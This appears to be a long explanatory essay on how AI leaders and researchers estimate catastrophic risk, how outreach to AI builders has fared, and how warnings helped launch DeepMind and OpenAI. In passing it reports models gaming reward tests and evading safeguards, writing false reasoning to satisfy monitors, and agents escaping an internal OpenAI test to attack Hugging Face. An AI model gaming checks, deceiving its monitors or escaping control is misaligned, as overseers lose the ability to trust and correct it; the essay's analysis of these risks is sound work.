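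Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has been the most willing to put a number on the risk. In a 2023 interview on *The Logan Bartlett Show*, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent. The figure covers misuse by people, organisations and states as well as failures of the AI itself, so it is not his estimate of the chance that alignment fails. In a September 2026 essay, he argued that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, but added that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026), a hostile commentary on AI companies' warnings, quotes the passage.

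Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Since then he has mostly avoided putting a number on the risk. In August 2026 he told a newsletter writer that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That statement is more useful than a probability in one respect, because it describes existing systems that other people could examine.

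Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that he had no figure for the risk, but that it was certainly above zero and probably not negligible. He, Altman and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Elon Musk's estimate as 10 to 30 per cent, at least as high as Amodei's.

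Mark Zuckerberg has been much less worried. In 2017 he called talk of AI doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". In July 2025, when he set out Meta's plans for superintelligence, he accepted that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it published, but he did not estimate the probability of catastrophe. Leaders of Chinese laboratories have said even less in public about extinction, and none seems to have given an estimate either. This is hard to interpret, because a company can take a risk seriously and prefer not to discuss it.

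The best-known technical dissenter is Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts his estimate of the risk below 0.01 per cent, and *The Economics of p(doom)* puts it at zero. In a 2019 essay, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans seek dominance because evolution made them social animals that compete for status, and that a machine could be intelligent without any such drive. This answers the fear that AI will resemble an ambitious person, but it doesn't fully answer the argument from instrumental convergence, in which a system with no desire for power still acquires resources because they are useful for its task. The main disagreement is over whether engineers can reliably prevent this. LeCun thinks they can, and he already knows the technology and the arguments well, so telling him about the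 risk again would be unlikely to change his mind.

### What the staff think

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times. Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

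The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman collects several higher figures from other researchers in the notes to an essay, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Because Williams's figure depends on those assumptions, it is compatible with a much lower overall estimate.

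Irving's figure comes from video interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. By the time SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* appeared, Palisade had recorded interviews with 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and published 12 of them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that absurdly high. Palisade admits that the interviewees are not a representative sample. It found them through its own contacts, many of them worked on safety teams, and people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

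The strongest claim about staff opinion comes from Axios, an American news site, which reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026), one of several accounts of the report, says that Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They described two technical problems. First, companies train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating for the reward, even if this means evading safeguards. Second, researchers had been checking models by reading their step-by-step written reasoning, but the newest models show less of it, and some produce a false version that satisfies the people monitoring them.

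Yudkowsky had warned of something similar in the 2010 paper, a system that behaves well because its developers are watching. The reported behaviour is weaker evidence of this than it may seem, since a model can learn to produce acceptable explanations because training rewards them, without any plan to deceive people later. But in either case the monitoring fails, and developers lose one way to find out whether the model plans to deceive them.

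The employees disagreed on a remedy. Some thought the problems were solvable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. An intermediate proposal was to use future frontier models only internally. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* also reports Anthropic's reply that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Anthropic has a point, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test inside OpenAI.

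Two dozen anonymous sources can't establish what most of the staff think, and alarmed employees have more reason to talk to a journalist. An open letter from July 2026, signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, is better evidence of how widespread the concern is. According to Infobae, the signatories asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

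Several employees also told Axios that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. If so, warnings can fail to reach the people who decide even within a single company. Pachocki, at least, seems to understand the risks. Two days before the Axios report, he published an essay calling for common limits across the industry, and Freedom Bunker quotes Altman calling it the most important thing OpenAI had published "in awhile".

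### Are the warnings marketing?

Sceptics think AI companies talk about danger because it makes their products seem powerful, which attracts investors. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* points out that, within the same two weeks, both companies published warnings that AI was outrunning regulation, released their most powerful models so far and filed confidential papers to sell shares. Withholding a model can also be less of a sacrifice than it appears. In April 2026 Anthropic received much attention for holding back its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities. But Logan Graham of Anthropic acknowledged that the company had never formally planned to make that version generally available, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

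Safety researchers have interests too, since their teams matter more if the danger is great. SMARTmania reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade that viewers should be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her.

The objection explains some of the timing and tone of company announcements, but it doesn't explain the belief well. Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity before he had an AI company to promote. The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 gave a median estimate of 5 per cent when most of them had nothing to sell, and Hinton and Coxon spoke out as they left their employers. Saying that a model is too powerful may attract customers, but a marketing department would not choose to publicise the details that reached Axios, such as that the model lies to the people checking it and that the company's executives are out of touch. Anthropic's shares fell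 below their initial offering price in early trading on the day of the report, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, though one morning's price can move for many reasons.

Commercial pressure can also make companies sound calmer than they are. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies trying to convince Wall Street that their business was sound while assuring governments that their models posed no unacceptable risk. Neither investors nor governments want to hear that the staff put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent. Coxon complained that the two companies were downplaying the power of what they were building.

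A public statement from an AI company is poor evidence of exactly how worried its leaders are, because it may overstate or understate their concern. Statements deserve more weight if they harm the speaker's interests or were made before the speaker had anything to gain from them.

### From belief to preparation

Researchers who take the risk seriously do not necessarily want AI development to slow down. In the latest AI Impacts survey, according to Portfolio, 34 per cent said they would be most optimistic if global progress over the next five years were faster than it is now, 34 per cent preferred slower progress and 29 per cent preferred the current pace. Far more, 72 per cent, favoured more safety research, which would require much less sacrifice than a slowdown from people whose careers depend on AI.

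The closest thing to a measure of the companies' actions is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected public documents and questionnaire answers on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The French company Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek failed.

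The lowest grades were for "existential safety", which concerns how companies plan to keep control of very advanced AI. No company scored above a C−, and most received a D or worse. This may be a slight improvement on the previous edition, for which Fortune (2025) reported only Ds and Fs. The reviewers acknowledged some real efforts, including Anthropic's filters against dangerous requests and Google DeepMind's commitments on monitoring, but judged them "entirely inadequate". They were also unimpressed by plans that depend on inspecting a model's internal workings or written reasoning, because detecting a problem does not prevent it.

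These grades depend heavily on the judges. The panel included Stuart Russell and David Krueger, who have warned about existential risk for years, and each reviewer decided how to weigh the evidence. A company that publishes little also tends to score badly, whatever it does in private. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* notes that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform. The index covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and the companies' responses to it. But a panel of worried experts is arguably the right one to judge whether the companies' plans match their leaders' stated fears.

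By that measure, a leader's stated probability of catastrophe is a poor guide to what the company does. Musk's published range is at least as high as Amodei's, yet the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team or was still engaging with existential safety. Meta ranked fourth, three places above xAI, although Zuckerberg had long dismissed the danger that Musk warned about. Three Chinese developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, had published no safety framework. The reviewers thought these companies' ratings reflected Chinese regulation more than the companies' own initiative, and described leaving everything to government guidance as "complete passivity".

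Some of the reviewers' complaints concern who can act on a warning. At OpenAI, executives could overrule the internal safety advisory group, and the Future of Life Institute recommended removing that power. At Google DeepMind, it remained unclear which internal body, if any, could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

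## How builders have been approached, and whether it changed their minds

Most documented outreach about AI risk has gone to researchers with no power to stop a project. A few attempts reached people who ran projects, but nobody systematically measured what those people believed before and after, so the best data are about the researchers, who are the less important audience. Ben Goertzel is one of the few builders who gave a full account of his reaction to the argument.

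### A builder who already knew the argument

Goertzel chaired the company Novamente and had helped to start OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. He knew the Singularity Institute well. It had given OpenCog seed money in 2008, and for a while he held the title of Director of Research there. In 2010 he wrote an essay, which the futurist think tank IEET carried on its website, explaining why he rejected what he called the institute's "Scary Idea". This was the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably wipe out humanity. He rejected it even though he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject.

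Goertzel complained that he couldn't find the argument properly laid out anywhere, and reconstructed it himself from four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with a roughly human set of values would soon drift away from them.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, a sudden intelligence explosion (a "hard takeoff") is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
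4. A hard takeoff that begins from anything less than a provably friendly design will probably produce a system with no respect for people's right to exist.

He agreed that the conclusion made sense if one accepted the premises, but he found only the first reasonably plausible and doubted the other three. He thought human values had changed throughout history without collapsing, and he expected the lead-up to a hard takeoff to be fairly gradual.

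He still accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity, and, like Karnofsky, he worried more about malicious people getting hold of early systems. He disagreed most sharply about what to do. A proof of safety would depend on assumptions about physics that might turn out to be wrong, and on a precise definition of friendliness that nobody had. Waiting for such a proof could mean waiting for ever, while people died of diseases that AGI might cure. He carried on with OpenCog because he preferred to build simple systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their ethics by experiment. Humanity could then decide whether to go further or pause.

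Goertzel's objection to demanding a proof of safety now looks stronger than the demand, since none of the leading companies has a provably safe design or is waiting for one. His plan also included a possible pause, which gave the institute a starting point for discussion. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) opens with Muehlhauser, the institute's director, listing what the two men agreed on, including that humanity was on a risky course.

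### Questions by email

Few others had read as much as Goertzel. In 2011 Alexander Kruel, who wrote on LessWrong, began emailing experts to learn how people outside that circle saw AI risk. *Interview series on risks from AI* reproduces his letter, in which he explained that he was neither a journalist nor an academic and offered further reading to anyone interested. Among other things, he asked for the probability that humans would go extinct within a hundred years because of a self-modifying AI that was "not provably non-dangerous".

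Kruel interviewed 37 people, most of whom found human extinction from AI implausible, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*. Pat Hayes, a veteran AI researcher, answered, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Brandon Rohrer put the probability below 1 per cent. Michael Dyer was certain that humans would lose their dominance, and thought their survival would then be up to the robots. Among the twenty who gave full forecasts, the median estimate was a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2035, so most of them can't have dismissed the danger because they thought such AI was impossible.

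Kruel was measuring researchers' opinions, and his letter would have been a weak way to change them. His question about extinction squeezed an unfamiliar theory into a dozen words, and a busy professor had little reason to follow it up. Some LessWrong readers worried that an odd letter from someone they didn't know would put researchers off the subject.

In hindsight his most important correspondent was Shane Legg, who had recently co-founded DeepMind. Legg ranked AI as the number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. He put the chance of human extinction within a year or so of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said that nobody had a good estimate. Legg was therefore already aware of the danger, but he also thought, much as Goertzel did, that abstract analysis of the problem would be shaky until people understood concretely how an AGI would work, which gave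 him a reason to keep building.

### Closed conferences

The Future of Life Institute tried a different method in January 2015, when it invited AI researchers and industry leaders to Puerto Rico for a long weekend with experts in economics, law and ethics. The organisers kept the media out, and nobody could share another person's statements without permission (Future of Life Institute, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015). Someone who runs an AI laboratory can admit to doubts more easily there than in an interview.

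About 80 people came. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 a year in review* reports that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety beforehand, and that by the end "essentially everyone" had signed an open letter calling for research to make AI more robust and beneficial. Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Daniel Dewey had drafted the letter and a list of research priorities, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Dewey worked. The letter later collected more than 5,000 signatures, some of them from staff at DeepMind and Facebook.

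Elon Musk attended, and soon afterwards promised $10 million for research. The Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) reports that by August the organisers had chosen 37 research teams to share about $7 million from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. These grants are the most concrete result of any outreach from the period. Musk also co-founded OpenAI before the end of the year.

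The signatures are weaker evidence that anyone changed their mind. The organisers chose whom to invite, and the description of what researchers thought beforehand comes from them. Signers also had to endorse very little. Yann LeCun could sign while considering the danger of extinction negligible, because a researcher can favour more work on making AI behave as intended without fearing extinction, especially if grants are available for that work.

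A second meeting, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, went further in what it put in writing. The participants discussed a long list of proposed principles, and the organisers kept the 23 that at least 90 per cent of participants supported. One is that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Another is that planning for catastrophic and existential risks should match their expected impact. Demis Hassabis and Musk both sat on a panel about superintelligence, so the discussion reached people who could make decisions. But the principles could not be enforced, and the 90 per cent rule favoured wording without specific commitments.

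Such meetings have continued. More than 300 researchers attended the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, which the non-profit FAR.AI held just before NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. They discussed evidence that leading models already deceive people and game their tests. A workshop of that size can introduce many people to the subject, but attendance figures can't show whether it changed anyone's mind.

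### An hour with a researcher

Vael Gates did ask people afterwards. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates picked 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, another leading conference, and found the other five through recommendations. This sample represents ordinary researchers much better than a conference guest list does.

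Gates presented each researcher with two arguments for danger: that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to stop people switching them off. The researchers were divided on both. Some thought that alignment problems would be solved in the normal course of development, or that tests would catch them before release. Others pointed out that humans are badly aligned too. Many assumed that somebody else was taking care of the problem.

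Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Gates (2022) reports in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* that 51 per cent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. Even with those who did not answer included in the total, more than 40 per cent of the 97 interviewees reported a lasting effect from a single conversation.

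That is an impressive result for an hour's interview, but the question was easy to answer yes to. Researchers were asked "Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs?" and could answer only yes or no, so someone who had merely learned that some colleagues worry about extinction could truthfully say yes. Gates also had no comparison group, and people who enjoyed the conversation may have overstated its effect out of kindness. The 15 per cent figure is more informative because it concerns actions, but it represents only about a dozen people. Oddly, none of them had said in the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment.

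Gates also found few ways to predict who would respond. Researchers who were at higher-ranked universities or whose papers were cited more were more likely to accept both arguments, but Gates tested many such relationships and did not correct for those that would appear by chance. Neither sympathy for the arguments nor a person's forecast of when AGI would arrive predicted a lasting effect. The best predictor was a person's answer when asked, during the interview, whether they had changed their mind about anything. Those who said yes were considerably more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49).

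Researchers who considered joining the field wanted to know which alignment problems were close to their existing work. Gates concluded that outreach should offer concrete projects researchers could add to their current work, because few people will abandon a research programme after one conversation. Researchers were rarely concerned unless they believed that AGI would eventually arrive, though Kruel's experts had shown that this belief was not enough.

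### What researchers like to read

Interviews take time, and written material can reach more people. *“AI Risk Discussions” website* announced an attempt to combine the two in a site with 83 of Gates's transcripts and an interactive guide to the arguments. Gates also helped test which existing texts and talks worked best. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* describes the pilot study, in which about 28 randomly selected conference authors went through the same eight pieces, about three and a half hours of material, in the same order. They rated each piece from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

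Participants gave their highest ratings to *More is Different for AI*, in which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argues from how systems change as they grow. Gates's own talk and an essay by Sam Bowman, another machine-learning researcher, came next. Ajeya Cotra's account of why alignment could be hard came second from last, and a talk by Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who estimated existential risk by multiplying six probabilities, came last. In their comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and the views of AI researchers, and they disliked philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

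Several people in the effective altruism movement, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, had admired the pieces at the bottom of the list, so their taste was a poor guide to what would persuade a machine-learning researcher. But the study was too small to rank pieces with similar scores reliably. One reader calculated that a gap as large as that between the top two scores, 5.7 and 5.4, would occur by chance nearly 30 per cent of the time. The fixed order could also have affected the ratings, since Carlsmith's talk came early and Gates's near the end.

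A bigger problem is that the study measured how much people liked the material but not whether it changed their estimate of the risk. Another reader noticed that the two least popular pieces were perhaps the most direct about existential risk. A gentle introduction to AI safety may please researchers because it leaves out the part they find hard to accept. They might then take up safety work that has little to do with catastrophe, which would be useful but was not the purpose of the outreach.

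Arkose, a non-profit, ran the largest recent programme of this kind, holding one-to-one calls with 311 experienced machine-learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. It reported that 78 per cent said the first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. An earlier Arkose funding appeal suggests that this figure covers only people who gave feedback. At the time of the appeal, 52 per cent of the people called had filled in the feedback form, and 79 per cent of those reported an acceleration. That is about 41 per cent of everyone called, if the call accelerated no one else's involvement. Arkose considered it a great outcome to bring a professor into the field one to three months sooner, a modest and probably realistic goal. It closed for lack of funding.

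These people had also agreed to a call about AI safety, and many may already have been moving into the field. Gates's random sample is a better guide to how an ordinary researcher reacts. Neither project is much evidence of how a chief executive would react, who has heard the arguments many times and has far more to lose by acting on them.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict events, has twice tested whether weeks of discussion change people's minds about the risk from AI. From June to October 2022 it ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, estimated the main risks to humanity. The organisers rewarded participants for sharing persuasive arguments. The experts gave much higher estimates of the risk from AI than the superforecasters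 did, and neither group persuaded the other much.

One possible explanation was lack of time. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never met the arguments before, and that even a clever person could not absorb them in a few months while also debating a dozen other subjects. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a second attempt, in April and May 2023, that dealt only with AI. Eleven sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and by video call. The researchers defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse so severe that humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

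| | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 AI experts | 11 AI experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Chance of AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping events | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. Little of this change came from debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

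Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. The sceptics gave powerful AI a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2100, slightly more than the concerned group did. The two groups disagreed about how fast the world can change. The sceptics started from the observation that it usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, the kind that Gates's readers had liked least.

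Rosenberg and colleagues then looked for events that might settle the matter by 2030. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Theoretical arguments had not persuaded most sceptics, but they said that a real demonstration would make them more worried. Still, learning whether this had happened was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only slightly, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average.

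In an example that Rosenberg and colleagues use to show what counted as an informative question, a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and the chance of some alarming discovery at 20 per cent. Her estimate of catastrophe would rise to 3.37 per cent if the discovery happened and fall to 0.41 per cent if it did not. (Weighted by their probabilities, these must average out at her original 1 per cent: 0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 ≈ 1.) The discovery would more than triple her estimate but still leave it far below 20 per cent. Real incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face may persuade more people than any essay, but there is no reason to expect one incident to convert a sceptic completely.

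Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary discussed why the concerned group relied on such arguments. One suggested that people who predict something unprecedented have to argue in steps because they have no precedent to cite. Another thought this was probably the explanation, but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one which can't persuade superforecasters to give a probability of even 1 or 2 per cent is probably not good enough. This is a reason not to assume that an unconvinced builder must be ignorant or greedy.

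The study had no comparison group and only 22 participants, who were chosen because they disagreed strongly. People with no settled view may be easier to move, and Gates noticed hints that researchers new to the subject were more likely to report a lasting effect. None of the sceptics took part as the head of an AI company. But for an outreach campaign, the most encouraging remark in the study came from a sceptic who thought that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance. Several others also considered their own low estimates worryingly high. A builder who thinks like this could agree to the campaigners' request without accepting their estimate of the risk.

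### Preparing the people already inside

Daniel Kokotajlo proposed relying on colleagues to answer the sceptics. In *Preparing for “The Talk” with AI projects* (2020), he imagined an AI project that must choose between deploying or enlarging a dangerously powerful system and holding back for more safety research. He expected most people in that conversation to know too little about the risks. Somebody would say that the new design was different from the ones people had worried about, or that their own safety measure had solved the problem. The outcome might then depend on whether one well-prepared colleague could answer.

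Kokotajlo wanted to find and help people who might be in that position and already understood the danger. They could have official lists of known safety problems and strategies, so they could ask how the new design dealt with each problem. Other writers could rework the main arguments for impatient, sceptical AI researchers. Shy people could get coaching, and arrogant or paranoid people could be told frankly how they came across. He also recommended role-play, as doctoral students rehearse a thesis defence.

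The aim was to gain time, perhaps a month. Kokotajlo guessed that an extra month at that point would increase the total amount of safety and policy work, weighted by quality, by 10 per cent, because more capable people would be paying attention and they would have a real system to study. He gave no calculation. As a rough check, if the field had worked at a steady rate for 20 years, or 240 months, 10 per cent of that would be 24 months of work, so the extra month would have to be 24 times as productive as an ordinary one. This is possible if thousands of people drop their other work to help, or if the AI does much of the research, but it is not a safe assumption if the company keeps its discovery secret.

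One commenter criticized the proposal on several grounds. If the usual arguments for danger did not apply to a new system, the commenter saw no reason to keep assuming it was dangerous. The commenter also thought an outsider who knew nothing about the project was more likely to be the amateur than the people who had built it. Finally, the commenter argued that delay could do harm. A system might be safe in careful hands, and a company with a good lead would have time to be careful, but stopping too early could waste that lead. For example, if a company is three months ahead of a reckless rival, a month's pause uses up a third of the time it could have spent going slowly.

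Kokotajlo did not change his position on expertise. He replied that building AI and making it safe are separate skills, and that a person can be excellent at one and a beginner at the other. Designs that people had once thought safe, such as an AI that only answers questions, had later turned out to have dangers. That is a fair reason to keep looking for dangers, but it can't show that any particular system is dangerous, and it did not satisfy the commenter. Kokotajlo did concede the point about delay. He had meant the month as an average over many situations, including some where it would be better not to wait at all, and he agreed that people would have to know the details before deciding.

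His concession strengthens the case for insiders, because only they will know the details. It also means their training should prepare them to find out whether a pause would help, as well as to argue for one. Another commenter doubted that anyone could identify the right people in advance. Kokotajlo thought it feasible if AI arrived within ten years, since it would then probably come from an already known organisation. He himself joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly.

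Nobody seems to have tested his proposal as he stated it. The companies now employ many people who understand the danger, as the open letter with 1,386 signatures showed, so this knowledge is less scarce inside them than he expected. It is less clear whether those people will have a say in the decisions that matter, since executives at OpenAI could overrule the company's own safety advisers.

### Whom to approach, and how

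Advocates of outreach disagree about where to start. Some think campaigners should find out who makes which decisions at an AI company and talk to those people, just as a firm selling software to hospitals finds out who signs the contracts. Getting someone to agree vaguely that AI is risky is of little use unless they also understand why a particular decision follows from it. But decision-makers are hard to reach and used to people wanting things from them, and the person with the title isn't always the one who decides.

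Others prefer to talk to ordinary staff, because ideas spread inside a company and an engineer may be the first to notice that a model is improving alarmingly fast during training. Talking to researchers is also good practice for talking to their bosses. The evidence from Gates and Arkose partly supports this approach. It suggests that many researchers will listen and that a few will do something different at work, but neither project measured whether their concern then changes a company's decisions.

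There is more agreement about how to talk to AI researchers, based mostly on experience. People who do outreach warn against treating them as enemies. A researcher accused by a stranger of hastening the apocalypse will probably stop listening, and may dismiss a better argument later because he thinks he has already heard it. When Goertzel wrote on his blog about his AGI project, for example, many commenters told him they hoped it would fail. IEET's copy of his essay quotes one who said that going ahead without being certain of safety was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel retorted that people who held back beneficial AGI were killing his grandmother.

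No experiment has measured how long such an encounter puts someone off. Goertzel was still willing to debate the Singularity Institute's director two years later, so the damage isn't always permanent. Fear of such damage may also have deterred funders from supporting Arkose. One of its guesses about why they had turned it down was that they worried clumsy outreach would make senior researchers less interested in safety than before.

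## How warnings can speed up the thing they warn about

Outreach can fail by putting people off or by making them too interested in AI. Someone who learns that AI could overpower humanity also learns that it could be extremely powerful, and may decide to build it.

A warning can create what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an attention hazard. In *Information Hazards* (2011), he stresses that drawing attention to a potent idea can increase risk even if the idea is already public. He distinguishes this from a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and from an idea hazard, in which a general idea is enough for a capable person to work out the details. Bostrom explains that there are countless ways to do harm, so adversaries must first find out which are worth pursuing, and a public debate about the worst threats helps them do so. A government that talks constantly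 about viral attacks suggests to its enemies that viruses make better weapons than explosives do.

Bostrom was mainly thinking of enemies, but most people who start AI companies don't want to hurt anyone. In one respect their good intentions make the hazard worse, because a warning also gives them a moral reason to build. They could reason that if somebody is going to create the first advanced AI, and it will shape humanity's future, it should be somebody careful, and most people think of themselves as careful.

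A warning can speed up AI development even if only one listener responds by starting an AI company. Suppose 20 capable people hear the warning, and each has a 5 per cent chance of responding this way. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one starts a company is about 64 per cent. Even if the other 19 do everything the speaker hoped for, they may not cancel the effect of that company.

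Bostrom did not conclude that people should keep quiet. He thought clumsy attempts to suppress an idea make it look more valuable, and he hoped that research into existential risk would reduce the risk on balance. In 2014 he published *Superintelligence*, a book-length warning about AI that two future founders of OpenAI read and recommended.

### DeepMind

JPT's *DeepMind and Google* opens with a talk Demis Hassabis gave in San Francisco in August 2010 about different approaches to building AGI. He spoke at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference, as did Shane Legg, with whom he was founding DeepMind. They hoped to meet the investor Peter Thiel, because ordinary investors had little interest in a company with no product and an aim that most scientists considered eccentric.

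Thiel had been an early funder of the institute, according to the New Statesman (2025). Alton's *The end is nigh* credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, and Thiel's firm then invested. Jaan Tallinn's fund joined two later rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. Thiel did not become an advocate of restraint, and the New Statesman quotes him as saying that "regulating AI hastens the antichrist".

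Legg already knew the warnings. He had once worked for Ben Goertzel, and the institute's Canadian branch had given him a $10,000 prize for his research. He ended his 2008 doctoral thesis by arguing that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster and bring unprecedented prosperity. This could be read as a warning about such a machine or as a reason to build one.

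Fear alone doesn't explain DeepMind. The LessWrong post *Book review*, on Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, describes Hassabis as valuing knowledge for its own sake and wanting to surpass Newton and Einstein in understanding reality. DeepMind also had no obvious rival to fear in 2010. People who worried about AI contributed mostly by bringing founders and investors together when few others took AGI seriously.

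### OpenAI

Elon Musk heard a warning about AI from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, when they met in 2012. By most accounts, Musk described Mars as a refuge for humanity, and Hassabis pointed out that a superintelligent AI could follow people there. Musk invested in DeepMind and later said he had wanted to keep an eye on AI. Google bought the company in 2014. That same year, Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter.

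Sam Altman recommended the same book on his blog in February 2015. In an email to Musk that May, he asked whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and answered "almost definitely not". He thought it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". The comparison is apt because fear of a German bomb had led the physicist Leo Szilard to press for an American one. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the email and Musk's reply that the idea was "Probably worth a conversation".

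Altman's email is the clearest record of an attention hazard influencing a founder. He accepts that the technology is important enough to consider stopping, decides that he can't stop it, and concludes that he should build it.

OpenAI's founders tried to act on the warning. Altman wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement", and in a November 2015 email that OpenAI has published, he said he planned to have the bylaws require board approval for the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

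But competition shaped the project before it had a name. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion of funding because $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, and the next day OpenAI raised everyone's salary by $100,000. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and asked his colleagues to give OpenAI "a high sense of urgency".

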